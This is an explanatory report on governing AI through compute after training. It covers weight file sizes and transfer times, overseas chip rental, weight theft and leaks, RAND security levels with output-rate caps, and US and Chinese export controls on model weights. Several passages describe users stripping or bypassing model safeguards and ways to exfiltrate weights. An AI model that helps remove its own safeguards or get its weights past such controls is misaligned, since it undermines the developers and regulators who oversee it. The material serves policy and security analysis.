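# AI compute governance after training: copied weights, distilled models and relocated inference

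## Compute governance and the life of a trained model

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means processing power and the chips that supply it. Training an advanced AI model often takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and running the finished model also requires chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union has since set extra requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

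"Compute" refers to both a stock of machines and an amount of work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation used in a training run to the distance a car travels, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Computation is measured in FLOP, and performance in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

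### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit how far governments can control the people who have it. Chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects. Outsiders can detect large concentrations of them, their holders can deny others access, and inspectors can count them. Sastry and colleagues also point to a feature of the current industry, which is that very few firms make the chips.

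The largest AI computing sites are the easiest to detect. In 2024 a leading AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates that the largest site it tracks, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity by November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI finds and measures these sites from news reports, satellite images, permits and company disclosures, without needing powers of inspection. It is harder to learn what happens inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software that reads power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

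Access to chips is relatively simple to deny. Whoever holds a chip decides who may use it and can disconnect it as a last resort. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can close an account. A chip running one customer's job is also unavailable to everyone else. Algorithms are harder to restrict because no one holder controls who may use them, and many people can use the same one at once. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

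Counting works well for hardware because chips have published speeds and memory sizes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip. But regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have had to rely on what developers tell them about how much of that capacity a particular training run used, because, as Ansari points out, none of them has an independent technical check.

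The AI chip industry remains concentrated, but the pattern has shifted since 2024. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all AI chips, a wider category, at about 70% and forecasts that it will fall as Google, Amazon and others design their own. TSMC makes those chips too. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

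### One model from training to use

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because the company published the main figures. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 1.6 trillion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Their trained values are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

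Most of those values come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in an enormous body of text. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The cluster used for this stage, with its buildings and electricity, is physical, but the input text and the resulting weights are information.

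Two rules of thumb, both from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turn such figures into compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more operations, for a total of about 6. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same ratio.

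Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formulas need the number of active parameters, which is 49 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its pretraining compute is therefore 6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 33 times too high and far above the threshold.

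The estimate is also rough because it leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text in the model's context. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because they mostly worked with passages of 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million, and although its designers cut the computation per token at that length to 27% of their previous model's, the formula will underestimate the computation needed for very long inputs.

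The South Korean company SK Telecom planned the training of its open-weight model around 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). For 33 billion active parameters and 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second over that period. At that rate, the same 512 chips would need about 14 months to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A cluster this small may also be harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as a job for tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which is true of frontier models. SK Telecom's model is competitive with strong open-weight rivals, yet 512 chips are about a fortieth of the 20,000 in a machine that Sastry and colleagues used to illustrate how visible AI supercomputers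 are.

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a predictor of text into something useful. Much of it is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model with far less compute than the original run. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and improved each with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It then combined them through distillation, training a single "student" model on the outputs of the specialists, its "teachers". DeepSeek owned all of these models, but distillation also works when the student and teachers belong to different organisations. Post-training still needs chips, as well as human labour to prepare examples and grade answers, but it does not need the cluster used for pretraining, so a later holder of the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped.

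When training ends, the chips are free for other work and the trained model remains as a file. At four bits per parameter, the precision DeepSeek uses for its expert blocks, 1.6 trillion parameters take up roughly 0.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Many companies keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. DeepSeek put its file on a public website, and a developer that does this cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

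Inference brings back the need for physical hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes around a hundred-billionth of the compute used in pretraining. Dividing one formula by the other shows that, in general, a model has to process three times as many tokens as it trained on before inference has used as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about 99 trillion tokens. Popular services reach that threshold. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, and cited an Amazon estimate of 90% for its own cloud.

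*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that all the experts must be loaded into memory even though only a few of them work on any one token. The machine therefore has to hold 1.6 trillion parameters to compute with 49 billion. This memory requirement rules out running a model of this size on a phone, but it does not tie the model to the chips that trained it, to their owner or to their country.

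### Creation, transfer and use

Rules can govern a model's creation, transfer or use. A duty to report a large training run concerns creation and falls on the developer. A licence requirement for sending weights abroad, or a duty to protect them from theft, concerns transfer and binds whoever holds the weights. Rules on use may bind a cloud company, a firm that sells access to the model, or the user. Each stage also requires different hardware. Creating a frontier model takes a cluster visible to satellites, transferring it takes a disk or a network connection, and using it takes chips in proportion to the workload.

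Sastry and colleagues divided the field into development and deployment, and argued that rules on deployment alone could not prevent the worst harms. A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that no regulator could find every copy, and a criminal group or hostile state that had stolen one would care little about penalties. Harm also doesn't have to grow with the scale of use. If one copy helps somebody design a new pathogen, the design can spread without the model. This is a good argument for acting when a model is created, but it also implies that much of what happens later is hard to control. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance will do less about small deployments, especially once weights are easy to obtain.

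Regulators have followed the argument for acting early. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls present-day compute governance "a governance of training". The European threshold, and an American one that the Trump administration revoked, are based on training compute and impose no obligations on inference. Ansari objects that developers and users now also gain capability after training, for instance by using more compute on each task.

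Some conduct falls under more than one heading. A firm that downloads DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fine-tunes it and sells access has received a transfer and is now using the model. The drafters of the law have to decide whether it has also created a new one. Distillation by an outsider is even harder to classify. The outsider uses the teacher model and creates the student, but a rule on the transfer of weights does not apply because the teacher's weights never leave their server.

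### The comparison with uranium

People who want to control AI through chips often look to nuclear non-proliferation, an analogy Sastry and colleagues work through in some detail. Uranium ore becomes concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or weapons material. Similarly, raw materials become chips, which data centres use to turn data into a model. In both cases, a regulator can watch a slow and expensive step between the raw input and the dangerous product. For uranium, this has meant record-keeping, export controls, serial numbers and international inspections.

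The comparison with nuclear controls is a fairly good guide to controlling chips. The chip industry is easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear exporters jointly control. But chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself, and they emit no radiation that a border post could detect. The nuclear regime also took decades and several crises to build.

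The comparison with nuclear material does not hold for a trained model. Inspectors can weigh the material that enters and leaves a nuclear plant, and a shortfall is a sign that someone has diverted some of it. A thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original intact, so an audit of the developer's files would find nothing missing. Ten thousand more copies would cost almost nothing and use no raw material. Sastry and colleagues accordingly rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability, but rate compute high on all three.

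Information alone is also less dangerous with nuclear weapons than with AI. Knowledge of weapon design has spread, but it has often not been enough to produce a weapon because the material remained hard to get. Model weights, by contrast, contain the result of training, the expensive step, so someone with moderate machine learning skill who obtains them can skip the training compute.

A model's weights cannot run until someone loads them onto chips, which are physical objects that a regulator can count and a supplier can withhold. Which of these can chip controls still affect after training has ended: the creation of further models from the first one, its transfer, or its use?

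## How model weights are copied and moved

How quickly a model can move depends largely on the size of its weights file, which follows from how many parameters the model has and how many bits the file spends on each:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can move them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Real transfers run somewhat below the rated speed, but even a line of 100 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, could finish in about a day.

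In October 2026 the French company Mistral released a model of this size, Mistral Large 4. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Yeniçağ's *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor* puts the training time at two months. A single chip would have needed more than 600 years to do the same work. Sending the trained model over the faster line takes about 1/6,500 of the two months of training.

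Developers can shrink the file by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Amazon's Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, comes in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters with 4-bit weights. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives a file size of about 610 gigabytes for Large 4 at 4 bits. The other sizes below come from the formula.

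| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 13 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 4 | 0.61 TB | 8 min | 1 h 21 min |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 4 | 0.55 TB | 7 min | 1 h 13 min |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 16 | 2.2 TB | 29 min | 4 h 53 min |
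| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 19 min | 3 h 7 min |

The calculated sizes are minimums. The formula gives just over 500 gigabytes for Large 4 at 4 bits, but the real file is probably larger because developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

### Routes out of the training site

Most copying is routine and done by the owner. A company that trains a model in one place and has customers in many will send the weights to other data centres, either its own or a partner's. Mistral planned to offer Large 4 in several regions, including through a European service that it runs itself. Lautier reports that Microsoft was the first cloud company to serve the model. The receiving site can use a different kind of chip. Amazon serves Ergo on its own Trainium3 processors, while outside users can run the same weights on Nvidia hardware.

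A developer that keeps its weights private has to protect each of these copies. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected them to increasingly confine the files to data centres.

Anyone can download a model's weights once its developer publishes them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Their licences set different terms, which matter mainly to companies with a legal department. Amazon lets users run, modify and redistribute Ergo, even commercially, as long as they follow its acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Mistral also allows modification but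 requires an agreement from anyone who resells access to Large 4 as a service.

A third route is to rent chips in another country, train a model there and take the weights home. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes one such operation. In March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives, which held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data, trained the model and returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

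The company thus used export-restricted chips without importing any. Nearly all the difficulty lay in the preparation and the outward journey. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program because they knew large changes would be hard once the data had left. They chose to fly because sending 80 terabytes over the internet could have taken months, which implies a usable connection of around 100 megabits per second. At that speed, 500 gigabytes of results would take about 11 hours to send. The 60 drives held 1.3 terabytes each on average, so the finished model would have fitted on one of them.

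The developer's name is not public, and the account relies largely on participants and a company registration in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's government was still checking the story a week later, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Huang and Lin also found it unclear whether anyone had broken American rules, partly because several intermediaries stood between the chipmaker and the user. But Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department under President Biden, told them that Chinese companies' remote access to American chips had been a consistent concern.

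Moonshot AI also rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters, whose report ran in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The United States has required licences for large rentals of this kind since November 2026.

Thieves can take weights too, although the most prominent prosecution for theft from an AI developer concerned documents about computing infrastructure. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI supercomputers, including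 chip designs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The documents would have helped a rival build a training cluster, but the rival would still have had to train its own model.

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA models, and within about two weeks someone had leaked them on a public file-sharing network.

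The public record is probably a poor guide to how often people steal model weights because, as SecurityWeek points out, the owner may never notice. A company that does find out has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### What a copy carries and what it leaves behind

A copy of the weights has all the capability that training produced, and the hundredth copy performs as well as the first.

The copy also carries whatever behaviour the developer trained into the model. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared. A downloaded copy starts out with the same tendency to refuse, but the new holder can change this with further training. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on open-weight models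 are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. His description is fair for determined users, but many people will run the model unmodified.

When model weights are copied, the provider's protections stay on the provider's servers. Mistral Large 4 was available only as a service for three weeks before its weights were released. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that from 6 October, Mistral monitored access, automatically blocked malicious requests, and gave selected security companies and state authorities a separate private connection to test the model's cybersecurity abilities. After the release, Mistral could still monitor its own service, but anyone with the hardware could run the model elsewhere without Mistral seeing their use or blocking their requests.

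Account bans depend on the same control. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If someone misuses a downloaded model, its developer has no account to close and often no way to learn of the misuse.

Some users have good reasons to want a model without these controls. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on Claude models misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open-weight models instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, cited similar defensive uses in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they accepted that the risks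 were real. Running a model outside its provider's control removes safeguards that hinder both attackers and defenders. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how much harm the model can do.

A copy of the weights also does not include any training the developer does later. Mistral kept training Large 4 with reinforcement learning during its three-week preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing computer commands, rose from 28% to 41%. A thief who had taken the weights on the first day would have had the weaker model and would have needed to train it further to catch up. This gives some protection to developers whose models improve quickly, but it helps less when the stolen version is already capable of serious harm.

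Someone who steals a model's weights gets only part of the knowledge needed to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes this knowledge as spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise. The thief can run the model, fine-tune it and study its structure, but would still lack the data, the results of failed experiments and the engineers needed for a successor.

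### Why publication cannot be undone

To withdraw a published model, a developer would have to find everyone who holds a copy and persuade or force them to delete it. The developer can remove the original download page, but it does not know where people sent their copies, which a licence like Ergo's allows them to share. It would also have to trace new versions made by others. Soon after Mistral published Large 4, for example, the company Unsloth was offering compressed versions as small as 233 gigabytes. No court has authority over every country where copies may exist, and one surviving copy is enough to restart distribution.

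Mistral treats this permanence as a selling point. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at the company, told Journal du Net that nobody would ever be able to cut off access to Large 4, because doing so is much harder once the weights are all over the internet. That is an advantage for a European customer worried about losing an American service. But if someone discovers a dangerous ability in the model a year after release, neither Mistral nor any government can take the model out of circulation.

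Stolen weights may spread less widely than published ones. A state or company that steals weights to gain an advantage would lose much of it by sharing them, and would increase the risk of discovery. The model may therefore stay with a single holder, whose own chips limit how much it can be used. Governments that identify the thief can try to restrict its supply of chips. If the weights were published, governments would have to consider every customer with enough hardware to run the model.

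But this containment depends on the thief, who can publish the stolen copy at any time. LLaMA's files leaked publicly even though Meta had meant them for a limited group. Recovering the stolen disk would not end the risk, because nobody could prove that it held the only copy. Nobody can respond, either, until the owner detects the theft. A single thief may also be more dangerous than thousands of ordinary downloaders if the thief is a hostile state with plenty of chips and the model is more capable than anything its developer would have published.

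### Protecting the weights

Protection makes sense only for weights that the developer intends to keep private. The usual scale for measuring it comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research institute, in 2024. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources, as a summary page, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The scale has five security levels, each of which describes the attackers that a system could probably stop:

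- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically and with limited effort.
- SL3: organised cybercriminals and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state cyber agencies.
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The levels measure resistance to an attacker, so a company cannot reach one simply by buying a list of products. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, defines the top level, SL5, only as security that "could plausibly thwart" operations by attackers whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public. Its drafters want requirements that a data centre can update and that still allow researchers to work productively. This is hard because the researchers who develop a model need to use its weights every day. SL5 is still partly a research project. According to the newsletter *Securing AI from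 exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is turning the level into a standard that AI companies could adopt, while the Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure clusters.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls for its weights. The company designed them mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers, so its target at the time was closer to SL3 than to SL5. One control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

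This kind of defence suits weights better than most secrets. RAND notes that a developer can centralise and secure weights, whereas technical know-how can be leaked in a short conversation. A weights file is also large enough to stand out in network traffic, unlike a password or a chip design.

The text a model writes is tiny compared with its weights. A token of English averages about four characters, or 4 bytes, so a 1-terabyte file is as large as 250 billion tokens of output. Amazon says Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on its service. An installation serving 100 users continuously at that speed would send about 1.3 megabits per second and need 72 days to send a terabyte of text. If the operator capped outgoing data at 2 megabits per second, users would notice nothing, but transferring the weights would take 46 days instead of 13 minutes. Theft would still be possible, but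 the security team would have weeks to notice the unusual flow and stop it.

The margin is smaller for a large service as a whole. Ten thousand users at the same speed would receive a terabyte of text in about 17 hours, so a limit works best close to the machines that hold each copy. The limit also has to be based on the smallest version of a model that would still be useful to a thief. Unsloth's smallest file for Large 4 is less than a quarter of the 8-bit size, although nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses. Network limits can't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, so developers also need to control who can reach the weights. The limits need exceptions for the owner's transfers, because each new data centre or cloud partner needs a connection that can carry the whole file in a reasonable time. That connection needs guarding for as long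 as it stays open.

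## Export controls on model weights

Technical defences protect a weights file only as well as its owner maintains them. Export control also legally requires the owner to get a government licence before sending the file to a foreign country or person. The United States adopted such a rule for model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. China proposed one in October 2026.

### The American rule of January 2025

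The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is best known for limiting chip exports, but it also added an entry to the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models.

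The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning, if their developers had not published the weights. A training run of that size would occupy about 23,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performed about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the speed implied by SK Telecom's training plans. The bureau saw no point in controlling smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

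Holders of covered weights needed a licence to export them to any country or transfer them within a foreign country. The rule exempted recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, subject to security conditions. The bureau would presumptively deny licences for all other recipients. It reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that further copying would be hard to stop.

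To slow the theft of model weights, one security condition required data centres to cap the output rate of every interface through which someone could reach the weights (regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). If a thief could still extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the interface could offer only a narrow, reviewed service such as inference. Extracting a 1-terabyte file in six months requires about 0.5 megabits per second.

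The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States, through a "foreign direct product rule", which applies US export law to something made abroad because of the American technology used to make it. The bureau treated a foreign data centre as a plant that produces weights, and its chips as a major component of the plant. If those chips were subject to US export controls, so were the weights the data centre produced for any closed model above the compute line. A developer in Paris that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send it to a company in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model on other chips would not have removed the requirement.

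It is less clear how the bureau would have detected a violation abroad, since a weights file need not contain any record of the chips or amount of compute used to produce it. The bureau's main leverage over a foreign developer would probably have been the threat of refusing it more chips. For training in American data centres, the bureau told cloud companies to be wary when a customer with a parent company outside the listed countries trained a model above the threshold, because the customer might send the weights to the parent's country.

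Foreign customers could still use any model through an app or a programming interface (API), since the rule added no restrictions on such access.

### Why published weights were exempt

The rule did not apply to published weights. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer therefore needed a licence to send a covered model to one company in Brazil but not to post the same file on a public website.

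The exemption also affected closed models, because the bureau saw little reason to guard a closed model if anyone could download a better one. It let the threshold rise with the best published model, so a closed model was exempt if its training had used less compute than it would take to match that model. For example, if matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. A company could also fine-tune published weights and keep the result private, provided that the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher.

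The weights of closed American models would not have stayed under export control for long. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026 and found it comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap is typical, a new American model's weights would have dropped out of the control roughly six months after release, because a Chinese company had published a comparable model.

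### Rescission and what remains

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before the deadline, according to Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The Trump administration said the rule had stifled American innovation. But the department left the text in the regulations, so for 18 months they contained a control on weights that the government had promised not to apply. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the press release was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

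The bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 15 November 2026, in a new rule mainly about remote access to chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rescission appears to leave the United States with no general licence requirement for model weights.

Narrower controls remain. A January 2026 rule on exporting H200-class chips to China requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item.

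Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026, a few days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Another US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

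The department's authority over access to a model is doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable, whose users send a prompt and receive an answer without seeing the weights. The department could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay considers access to the weights a probable release of technology, so a letter that only stopped a company from sending its weights abroad would have a stronger legal basis. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, has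 asked a court to strike down the June letter.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

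The proposed bans cover narrow, sensitive cases. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they include large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category of highly sensitive information, and then offered as services. They also include tools that generate malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, and high-performance AI agents for defence or core government systems.

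The licence requirement matters more for ordinary developers. According to ChinaTalk (2026), it would apply to the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

"Core technology" includes the weights, important checkpoints saved during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for faster training and inference. With some exceptions, a separate entry would require a licence for models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data.

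As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test covers more Chinese models than the compute test because developers short of compute build very large mixture-of-experts models, but a developer can avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and about 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, falls below both thresholds and would need a licence only if it ranked high enough. The ranking test is hard to predict because the draft does not specify whose rankings count and allows several measures, from overall performance to training efficiency and the volume of use worldwide.

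The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The commerce ministry can add further cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence to use model weights as an example of the licensing case. ChinaTalk connects the change-of-owner provision with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. The Chinese authorities later reversed the purchase.

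The draft treats model weights separately from services that run the model, much as the American rule did. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry said access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps would remain outside the restrictions. Publishing weights is harder to classify because the developer may have no dealings with the people who download them. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source release. According to Akin, it is unsettled which activities companies must register.

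Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the new controls. Kimi K3's published weights could therefore keep circulating. For new releases, China's commerce ministry has proposed automatic licences but has not published all the details. If approval is automatic, the licence would mainly record who publishes what, but if approval comes with conditions, the government could block a release before anyone downloads the weights.

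ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, but some have instead become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company that keeps its weights can charge for all access to the model.

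The public comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the additions as a proposal, while the registration duty remained in force.

The official case for the draft is that it would protect Chinese technology as well as prevent misuse. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report, said that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports it too, and has to stop its core technologies from leaving the country.

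### The dispute over open weights

People who want to restrict open weights start from the fact that developers lose control of a model after releasing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried in 2025 that holders of the weights could remove the safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber weapons. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without them. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, which develops open models, is also worried. He said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

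The bureau also emphasized the benefits of open weights. Small research groups can study a model's safety and develop defences against cyberattacks only if they can obtain the model. Small companies can build products that leading developers lack the expertise or interest to make, such as translation software. Governments and independent researchers can assess the risks for themselves. When developers keep weights closed, the bureau said, only the developers, their negotiated partners and anyone who steals the weights can work with them.

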